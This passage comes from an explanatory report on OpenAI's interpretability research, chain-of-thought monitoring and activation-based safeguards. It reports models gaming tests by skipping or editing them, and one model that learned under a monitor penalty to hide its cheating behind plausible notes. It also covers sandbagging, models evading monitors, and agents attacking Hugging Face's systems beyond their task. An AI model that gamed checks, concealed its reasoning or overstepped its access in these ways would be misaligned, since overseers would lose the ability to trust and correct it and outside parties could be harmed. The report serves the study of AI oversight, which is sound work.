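The team also studied the circuit a model uses to close a list with one bracket or, if the list is nested, two. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough.

An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The researchers therefore expected the model to write too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. They also expected a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment to make it write too many. Both errors occurred. Long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as the circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because a mistaken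 explanation would have been unlikely to predict errors that nobody had seen.

The explanation of how a model tracks a variable's type is less complete. Suppose a program defines a variable called "current" as either a set or a string. When the name appears again, the model has to choose between code that adds to a set and code that extends a string. The team believes one attention head copies the name "current" onto the token that gives the variable's type. When the name reappears, a later head uses the copied name to find that token and copies the type forward. This describes how the information moves, but not every step of the computation.

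| Task | Parts in the explanation | Their connections to the rest of the network | The team's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | "Confident" |
| Closing a list | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the account | "Reasonably confident" |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 | "Believe" |

Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of one researcher's time on each. These examples do not show how many of a model's behaviours would be this clear. The team thought the connections in the list and variable circuits would be hard to trace without knowing the task first, which would be a serious limitation in a search for unknown faults.

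### What sparsity costs

Making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but also makes it worse at predicting code. The researchers eased this trade-off by enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which made the model both more capable and easier to interpret. The larger network had more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron had fewer of them.

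This result is encouraging, but it comes from small models. Gao and colleagues' main scaling experiment used models with between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. They said that going beyond tens of millions while keeping the models interpretable "remains a challenge".

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of that computation is wasted, for example on the many neurons that stop working during training, and better training methods could reduce this waste.

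The rest is harder to avoid because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On an H100, a widely used AI chip, the circuits designed for blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues concluded that even purpose-built hardware could not make this kind of model as efficient as a dense one.

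### What OpenAI could win

OpenAI was therefore not planning to build its products this way. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Gao (2025) wrote that the team was unlikely ever to be able to train frontier models directly with the method. The team mainly hoped to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. If small and large models share the same basic circuit patterns, researchers could learn the patterns in the interpretable model and then look for them in larger ones.

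Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, asked in a comment on Gao's post how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles. Those circuits presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The 20 Python tasks provide little evidence on his question, because each has a clear right answer that depends on a few earlier tokens, while a model's goals could affect everything it writes.

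Three weeks after the announcement, Gao (2025) made a personal case for the bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao hoped interpretability would expose scheming that a model's behaviour does not reveal, which was also a goal of the Superalignment plan. Gao also argued that researchers who know why an alignment method works can better predict when it will stop working. The essay admitted that fully understanding neural networks "might not even be possible", but said the point of research is "to make big bets with big payoffs". Gao proposed a nearer target than GPT-3, an interpretable version of GPT-1, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

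Gao acknowledged that the field still had far to go. Neurons picked at random from the sparse models were generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every existing technique scored zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers had devised. One commenter doubted that the goal made sense, since a model may contain more detail than any person can hold in mind.

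### Two ways around the cost

OpenAI proposed either to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models or to find more efficient ways of training models to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues began work on extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one. They connected the two models at every layer with "bridges", small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's. Training penalises poor translations. It also penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of a hybrid that combines the early layers of one model with the later layers of the other.

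If the bridges work, researchers can change a channel they understand in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense one:

change in dense activations = *s* × (*a*′ − *a*) × *r*

Here *a* is the sparse channel's activation on the real prompt, and *a*′ is its activation on an alternative prompt. The list of numbers *r* translates the channel into dense activations, and *s* sets the strength of the change, from 0 to 1.

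The researchers gave a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and used the sparse model's quote type classifier to push the dense model towards a single mark. This made it much more likely to write one. In the other experiment, they altered a channel that encodes whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon where none belonged, though the effect was weaker.

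These experiments suggest that the channels match something the dense model uses, but they do not show that the dense model computes its answers in the same way. The team also chose both channels by hand, in a very small model.

Gao and colleagues thought bridges might be practical for frontier models if researchers trained a bridged sparse model only on important situations, such as those involving deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. They said this could be a valuable tool for safety cases, which is the study's most direct link to OpenAI's safety procedures. But such a model, like an activation detector, would depend on the examples used to train it.

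Outside researchers have made progress on reducing the compute needed for training. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) restrict a model's activations instead of its weights. At each layer, only a few features from a very large dictionary can be active, and the next computation can use only those features. The dictionary follows a fixed mathematical rule, so the chip can calculate each feature when needed instead of storing them all. The team estimated that training a model with 1.3 billion weights this way takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an equally capable dense one, compared with OpenAI's figure of 100 to 1,000 times.

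However, the two methods simplify different things. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao explained that activation sparsity limits how often each feature is active, but not how many other features it connects to. Those connections make a circuit hard to follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists weight-sparse training among methods that make models interpretable by design. Gao, by contrast, described having to train a special model as a downside that the team accepted to get very clean circuits.

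### Do the circuits show what the model really does?

The main technical objection came in February 2026 from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), research done under an Anthropic fellowship. Drori trained small weight-sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced OpenAI's main result. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two language tasks, and a less consistent advantage on a third. But Drori also found signs that pruning can produce circuits the original model does not use.

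One test used a nonsensical task, in which the circuit had to finish a sentence with "when" if it mentioned a woman's name and "is" if it mentioned a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing between "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, pruning changed what nodes meant, and one node that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names in the pruned one.

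Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was ill, Mia visited him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get the right answer by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. The full model did not depend on this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used the shortcut and failed almost completely on same-gender sentences. Someone who studied only one of these circuits would have wrongly concluded that the full model depended on the shortcut too.

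A commenter on Drori's post explained how pruning can mislead. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, although removing either one alone would change it by 3. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore. Restoring only one of the pair would change the answer and reveal the mistake.

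Drori's experiments differed from OpenAI's in ways that may have made the problem worse. The models had only two layers, and Drori set discarded nodes to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. According to the post, the results are evidence against the pruning method but only weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising.

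Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem in their paper. A stricter standard, called causal scrubbing, requires that the answer stay the same when an irrelevant node is given any value it takes in normal use, not just its average. The team's circuits did not fully meet this standard. The team argued that using averages was unlikely to make circuits look much better than they were, and pointed out that deleting the circuits ruined the model's performance.

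The objection most weakens the claim that circuits are 16 times smaller, because that figure depends on pruning both the sparse and the dense model. If the method finds circuits that a model does not use, their size is a poor measure of how tangled the model is. The account of list brackets holds up better because its prediction about long lists came true in the complete model.

### Testing the idea one weight at a time

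Later research tested OpenAI's central idea without relying on pruned circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed rules for those places, such as "the token follows a quotation mark".

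To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If *L*₀ is the model's normal loss, *L*₁ its loss without the weight, and *L*ᵣ its loss with the weight restored under the rule, then:

recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001. The recovery is 0.9. A rule that applied everywhere would score 1 but explain nothing, so the researchers also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply and required that recovery to be low. They rejected any rule that covered more than half of the text and tested the remaining rules on text the language model had not seen.

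About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable short description of when they matter, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Those two models also differ in other ways, including their training text. A fairer comparison, between one of Drori's sparse models and a dense model with the same design, gave 9.6% and 1.5%. This is good evidence that sparse training makes a network easier to understand. But most of the weights sampled from OpenAI's model still had no such description, and knowing when a weight matters does not explain what it contributes.

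Other work suggests that researchers may have less need for sparse models. OpenAI had said that dense networks seemed impossible to understand because most of their neurons do many things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace circuits. If this works for complex behaviour, researchers could study existing models directly, without training a sparse one.

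OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* was part of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The abstract on the conference's site still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult. OpenAI does not appear to have published a larger weight-sparse model since.

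## Why did OpenAI make chain-of-thought monitoring its primary bet?

In November 2025, OpenAI published circuits that explain how a very small model closes a quotation mark. Its reasoning models are far larger, and they write at length about what they intend to do before they do it. By the time it published the circuits, OpenAI had spent more than a year trying to use this writing, known as the chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work outside training. He also warned that the company was becoming less able to rely on it.

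### Why a model might not hide its plans

The case for the method starts with what training rewards. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought *c* and then produces an answer or action *y*. If training scores only the result, then:

reward = *r*(*y*)

The reward formula does not include the chain-of-thought text *c*. If a coding model writes that it will store the three expected answers and then does so, it earns the same reward as a model that writes something innocent and cheats in the same way. Training therefore does not directly favour the innocent text. Pachocki found this idea "appealingly scalable" because OpenAI can train harder on results without pushing the text to look good.

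This explains why a model might not learn to conceal a plan, but not why it would write the plan down in the first place. Baker and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning searches for whatever text makes a high-scoring answer more likely. Since the model first learned from human writing, the most useful text will probably be ordinary language about the task. Once a model has written that a problem looks hard and that it could skip some tests, cheating becomes a more natural way to continue than an honest repair:

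P(cheat | *c*) > P(honest repair | *c*)

Another reason is the design of language models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argued that models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. To take more, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in at the first layer.

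OpenAI bet that the most worrying new abilities would come from longer reasoning, and that a monitor could read that reasoning. This does not cover things a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki acknowledged that a model might not write down bad tendencies that do not depend on its chain of thought.

### Hiding the reasoning to protect it

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, in September 2024. Users saw a model-written summary of its reasoning but not the chain of thought itself. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that the hidden chain of thought might let it "read the mind" of the model, for example to look for signs that the model was manipulating a user. For this to work, the model had to be free to express its thoughts, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. OpenAI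 also did not want to show users a chain of thought without that training.

Baker and colleagues later gave an example of the conflict. A model asked for help making a dangerous chemical may recall details about it before deciding to refuse. A company that shows users the chain of thought has to train the model to leave those details out, which may also teach it to hide harmful intentions.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons for hiding the reasoning. In 2024 it said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring, but did not rank them. Two years later Pachocki said the main reason was to protect the reasoning from training pressure, and that preventing rivals from training models on it was secondary. Outsiders cannot check this ranking, because both motives led to the same decision. But OpenAI also adopted a rule against supervising the reasoning during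 training, which would not keep the text from competitors.

OpenAI did not leave the chain of thought entirely alone. In the o1 announcement, it also said it had taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. Baker and colleagues later warned that training a model on examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning could make its chain of thought less revealing.

Hiding the text also disadvantaged people outside OpenAI. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison complained that customers had to pay for reasoning they could not see. Outside safety testers need OpenAI's permission to read it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research had access to Astra's chain of thought for two days of a three-day test, but had no access to the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

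### What the monitors caught

The strongest early evidence came in March 2025, when Baker and colleagues monitored OpenAI's most advanced model during training. The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it discovered two ways to cheat that worked on almost every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made it skip the tests. A simple text search could find both afterwards, so the researchers could count how many cases each monitor had missed.

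Both monitors were GPT-4o with the same instructions. One saw only the model's actions and outputs, and the other also saw its chain of thought.

| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both combined | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor that read the reasoning missed 5% of the cheating, compared with 40% for the monitor that did not. Precision, the share of alarms that matched one of the two known hacks, understates both monitors' accuracy because they were meant to detect any kind of cheating, and some of the remaining alarms were probably right.

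The monitor also found cheating limited to particular tasks, such as code that read the expected answers from the test files. The researchers used its alerts to fix the training tasks during the run. The monitor detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, though they thought they would soon have noticed them too. They found the early exits at the same time as the monitor. The experiment cannot show how much cheating the monitor and the researchers both missed.

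OpenAI also came to depend on the chain of thought for other safety research. It trained its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against scheming. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. OpenAI cautioned that these results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

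If a monitor can detect plans to cheat, an obvious next step is to penalise the model for them. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They made it possible for the model to edit the tests but told it not to, and they counted a solution as cheating if it passed only because of those edits. A GPT-4o monitor read only the chain of thought. Without a penalty, the model cheated increasingly often during training, but its chain of thought showed the cheating so clearly that halfway through, the monitor caught nearly every case.

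The researchers then changed the reward so that the model had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor:

reward = 1 if the tests pass and the monitor sees nothing wrong, otherwise 0

Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest repair succeeds three times in ten and editing the tests always works. With the penalty, honest work earns an average reward of 0.3, open cheating earns 0, and cheating that the chain of thought doesn't reveal earns 1. Honest work is now better than open cheating, but a model that finds hidden cheating still earns the most from it.

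Early in training, the penalty led the model to solve more tasks honestly, and it cheated no more than before. Later it learned to write plausible notes about which files to check, then edited the tests anyway. At the end of training it still cheated less than the model trained without a penalty, but it cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

This is worse for safety than the fall in cheating suggests. Imagine that cheating drops from 50 runs in 100 to 20, while alarms drop from 49 to none. A developer with no other way of detecting cheating would conclude that it had stopped. Baker and colleagues could see the remaining cheating in their experiments only because they had built tasks where a program could detect it without reading the reasoning. They thought developers might therefore have to leave the chain of thought alone and accept somewhat less capable or more expensive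 models, a trade-off they called a "monitorability tax".

The result complicates an older idea in alignment, that a model is safer if people supervise each step of its reasoning as well as its answers. It also matches Leike's 2023 warning about training a model against the tools meant to inspect it. Hiding was easy in the demonstration because the monitor could not see the model's actions, and a model might find it hard to cheat in more complicated ways without writing about it. But the researchers expected more capable models to need less text to do so.

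They were also concerned about weaker, unintended pressures. If a developer fixes only the hacks that a monitor finds, training may reinforce the ones it misses. Penalizing long chains of thought could have a similar effect by teaching a model to do more of its reasoning in its activations.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

In July 2025, Pachocki and several OpenAI colleagues wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with researchers from rival companies who shared the concern. Korbak, a co-author, later named four things that could end the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning: reasoning that drifts away from readable English, direct training pressure on that text, indirect training pressure on it, and new designs that let a model reason without words.

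To find out whether any of this was happening, OpenAI needed a measure. In December 2025 it introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. OpenAI tested in three ways how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour:

- Intervention: change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process: choose problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and see whether the monitor can tell which the model used.
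- Outcome: choose a behaviour that a program can check, such as reward hacking, and see whether the monitor can detect it.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores 0 because it clears no innocent ones.

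Most of the results were encouraging. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching actions and outputs in almost every test, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Monitorability changed little over two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, though OpenAI acknowledged that two runs were limited evidence and that larger ones might be different. But scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user.

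The most important result for the future came when OpenAI compared models whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of 100. At the same level of ability, a small model that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. A larger model can do more computation between one word and the next, so it can write out less of its reasoning. Choosing the small model takes more computing power to run and gives up a little capability, which is the tax that Baker and colleagues had described. However, OpenAI had trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the trend.

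OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". This helped, but mainly because the models produced new chains of thought, which were more revealing than their answers. This suggests that asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for reading its reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that chain-of-thought monitoring could become a "load-bearing" layer of control. It later released data and code for many of the tests and added the full results to the safety reports of several earlier models so that others could follow the trend.

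### Good news in March 2026

Even if training does not teach a model to hide its reasoning, a capable model might be able to do so on purpose. In March 2026 OpenAI tested for this ability in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase letters or ending every sentence with a given word. The leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often continued to break the instruction after writing that they were breaking it.

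Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, and telling a model that someone was monitoring it also raised its control score slightly. But longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the score. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten while researchers trained it on mathematics. Developers were increasing both reasoning length and reinforcement learning, so the trend seemed to favor monitoring. OpenAI judged that models' control of their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

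OpenAI also said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Following a rule about lowercase letters is only a rough substitute for hiding a plan. OpenAI called the test a "canary" that might give early warning of a change, and promised to report the score for each new frontier model.

In the same month, OpenAI described how it was using the method on its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and had found agents that were too eager to work around restrictions, but no sabotage or scheming. Reviewing a session after it ends can reveal patterns of misbehaviour but cannot stop the actions reviewed. The finding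 of no scheming also depends on how well the monitor can detect scheming.

### The rule OpenAI broke by accident

The argument for trusting a model's chain of thought assumes that it isn't graded during training. In reinforcement learning, another model often grades the answers. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that in part of the training for several released models, this grader could also read the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such mistakes and ran it on past training.

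OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accidental grading had probably done little damage. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores. The models' monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got the same monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

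The reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had raised. The remaining concern was about rare behaviour that the tests could miss. If a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalizes it only in those, that would be 15 in every million attempts in the training run (0.015 × 0.001). (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently in error.) This would not change the average scores, but the training run might be large enough for the model to learn to stop mentioning its wish. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed signs of bad goals.

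OpenAI had also run experiments on how much grading it takes to make a model hide things. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and they did not produce substantial changes. The reviewer found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had measured, but noted that a model might learn to leave out a rare confession much faster than it learns to change its general style.

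If the reviewer is right, the greatest loss would be knowledge of the models' goals. A model that had learned not to mention a bad goal would probably still have to plan a complicated attack in writing, so a monitor could catch the attack, but OpenAI would have lost its chance to discover the goal beforehand. Redwood also thought other problems might matter more than the accident, including training new models on text from older ones. It reported that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning for three of its models, so a rule against grading the reasoning is evidently hard to follow at this scale.

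### What Pachocki argued in "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* three days later. Its main claim is that AI systems' intelligence is growing faster than people's ability to understand and check them. He expected this to continue until AI systems did much of the work of improving themselves, and wrote that the prospect called for "extreme caution".

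Pachocki described AI as "grown more than designed" and compared research on its internals to neuroscience, in which people can learn about small mechanisms without being able to explain the whole. Leike had used the same comparison more hopefully in 2023, arguing that a network is much easier to measure and alter than a brain. The two views are compatible, since perfect measurements have helped OpenAI explain individual features and small circuits but have not yet produced a complete account of any large model.

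Pachocki sees generalisation as the central difficulty, because a model rewarded for good behaviour in training will later face situations that training did not cover. He distinguished goal alignment, which means trying to do what people ask, from value alignment, which means acting on good principles even when instructions are unclear or nobody is watching. One way to train for this is to reward behaviour that fits written principles, which works well on average but depends on what the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents refrained from manipulating people but attacked computer systems outside their task.

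The other way is to draw on good examples in the data the model first learns from. But later training on very hard goals can teach a model to reinterpret its good principles until they permit whatever it is trying to do. Pachocki saw no prospect of a satisfactory theory to predict when either method will fail, at least without help from more powerful AI. He therefore considered the ability to test alignment methods "arguably even more important" than the methods themselves.

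In this context, he called chain-of-thought monitoring the primary bet, meaning OpenAI's main way of checking its alignment work. He did not claim that monitoring makes a model behave well. OpenAI was already using the method daily, and he described it as "extremely important" in the company's work up to then and still "critical" for studying Astra. It was uncertain how long the method would keep working.

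Pachocki then wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons:

1. Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AI systems and use tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is harder to keep a separate space that training leaves alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
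3. Models are becoming much more capable without writing any reasoning at all.

He did not think these problems were impossible to solve. He hoped to learn how different kinds of training affect the chain of thought, and to combine reading it with monitors that have access to the model's activations. But he expected AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident people could be in monitoring.

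The rest of the essay is about what to do in the meantime. Pachocki thought the best argument for continuing quickly was the need for AI systems that can defend against other AI systems, particularly in cybersecurity, but he did not think this excused recklessness. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted companies' voluntary safety policies to become widely required standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until then.

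### The evidence behind the warning

Most of the figures behind the essay come from Astra's system card, in which OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The best evidence for Pachocki's second reason is the test of control that had given reassuring results in March. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra could write long passages of correct reasoning while switching between capital and lowercase letters. The rise across these three models is large, though the 15.4% maximum from March is not directly comparable because it was not limited to reasoning of a particular length.

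The trend within training had also reversed. In March, more reinforcement learning seemed to reduce one small mathematics model's control over its reasoning. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not know why, but it was fairly confident that significant grading of the chain of thought had not caused the increase. The March researchers had rightly doubted that their result would last, and their test served as the early warning they had intended.

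On the third reason, OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning and found that it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task it could manage without written reasoning had grown about tenfold. OpenAI had no plans to offer users this mode, but Astra often wrote very little anyway. Its chains of thought were shorter than Sol's at the same setting and more often empty. This explained most of the drop in monitorability, and most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length. The finding fits the concern about larger models that OpenAI had raised in December 2025.

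Astra was harder to monitor than Sol in two sets of tests, even when it wrote at length. One set concerned destructive actions. In the other, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, which shifted Astra's answers. Astra's chain of thought gave medical reasons that seemed independent of the opinion, so a monitor could not easily tell that the opinion had affected the answer. On impossible coding tasks, Astra was harder to monitor when its reasoning was short. This was mostly due to where the monitor set the boundary between cheating and honest work, but Astra also tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the rule. OpenAI did not consider this proof of deliberate concealment.

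Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, though OpenAI thought the danger might be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

Pachocki's first reason has less direct evidence, because the system card includes no measurement of how far supervised conversation has affected private reasoning. Such an effect is plausible because the same weights produce both the conversation and the reasoning. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that, for this reason, training a model's visible answers might change its hidden reasoning.

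A fourth possible cause, a technique called recurrent depth, is disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used the technique, which reduces the computing power needed for each prompt but leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language. Ryan Greenblatt, who had contributed to Redwood's review, called it possibly the worst development for AI safety so far. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki said the reporting was "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. OpenAI said in the system card that it was quite confident that changes to the model's design did not explain the increase in control. It did not say the same about Astra's ability to work without writing, although it found that the two had risen together.

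OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model to be better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The comparison is still useful because the flags covered behaviour such as deleting data or switching off monitoring, which a monitor can often recognise from actions alone, and actions-only monitoring worked better on Astra than on Sol. But a monitor given both the actions and the reasoning generally did worse on Astra, so some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

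Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to judge from actions alone, and the chain of thought used to be a good way to tell it from unintentional failure. OpenAI also relies on the chain of thought to find out whether a model knows it is being tested. It found signs of this awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated tasks and 2.8% of Sol's, but the true figures could be higher if the models did not always write down their suspicions.

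Outside research supports the concern. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought. An earlier paper by researchers at the institute, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026), examined how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI still called preserving this kind of monitoring a "core goal" of its research, but said the results showed why auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought are important. It also wrote in the system card that it would not accept a further decline in monitorability past a certain limit without new ways to show that alignment generalises. This nearly makes monitorability a condition for future models, but OpenAI did not publish the limit, so outsiders cannot tell when a model has reached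 it.

### Is reading a chain of thought interpretability?

OpenAI's use of the phrase "chain of thought interpretability" in November 2025 suggests that reading a model's chain of thought is a form of interpretability. The strongest argument for this is that the text is in some ways more like an activation than like an ordinary answer. Baker and colleagues grouped chains of thought and activations together as "latents", parts of a model's computation that people often do not see and that training does not restrict. On a difficult problem, the text can also be part of the model's calculation, so reading it is a way to observe the calculation as it happens.

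The argument for chain-of-thought monitoring holds only while training doesn't target the chain of thought and the model needs it to reach its answer. Once a developer rewards a chain of thought for looking good, it becomes more like an answer. If the model can reach the same result without it, the text may only comment on the result. Astra's system card gives evidence of a shift in that direction, so reading the chain of thought may count less as interpretability for later models than it did for o1.

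OpenAI's tests also measure prediction, which is narrower than understanding. Baker and colleagues argued that developers should care whether a monitor can predict a particular fact *v* about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. The chain of thought then needs only to contain the information relevant to predicting *v*, in a form the monitor can read. It could therefore work well for detecting cheating while explaining very little about how the model wrote the code.

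Some of the December 2025 tests come closer to explanation. In the tests with hints, the monitor has to find out what changed the model's answer, so these tests fit OpenAI's broad definition of interpretability well. Even so, OpenAI described chain-of-thought monitoring as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, not a replacement for it. It suggested comparing the two on the same tests, which would show whether activation-based methods can detect things that the chain of thought leaves out.

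Interpretability, broadly defined, went from an admitted gap in OpenAI's 2022 plan to the company's main way of checking alignment, then began to become less reliable as the models improved. If the term covers only the study of a model's internals, most of that rise took place in a related field. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki spent a few sentences on the study of internal mechanisms, compared it with neuroscience, and discussed activations mainly as something monitors could read when the text was no longer enough.

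## How did detectors that read model activations enter OpenAI's safeguards in 2026?

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems while attempting ExploitGym, an evaluation that required them to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Constantin reported Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its released models had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. Part of the problem was therefore that OpenAI had not applied similar protection to its own research.

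OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. It also held back some larger training runs. On 18 August, it published a description of a new monitoring system that starts by reading the model's activations, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run.

### A check at every token

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a system in which small classifiers examine the model's activations at every token it generates. When the classifiers find a possible problem, they pass it to automated investigators, which use much more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, any readable reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

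OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. If the system flags that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is the right default. But the first 30 minutes start only when the system detects the activity, and a fast agent could do a lot of damage in the hour that the two limits allow.

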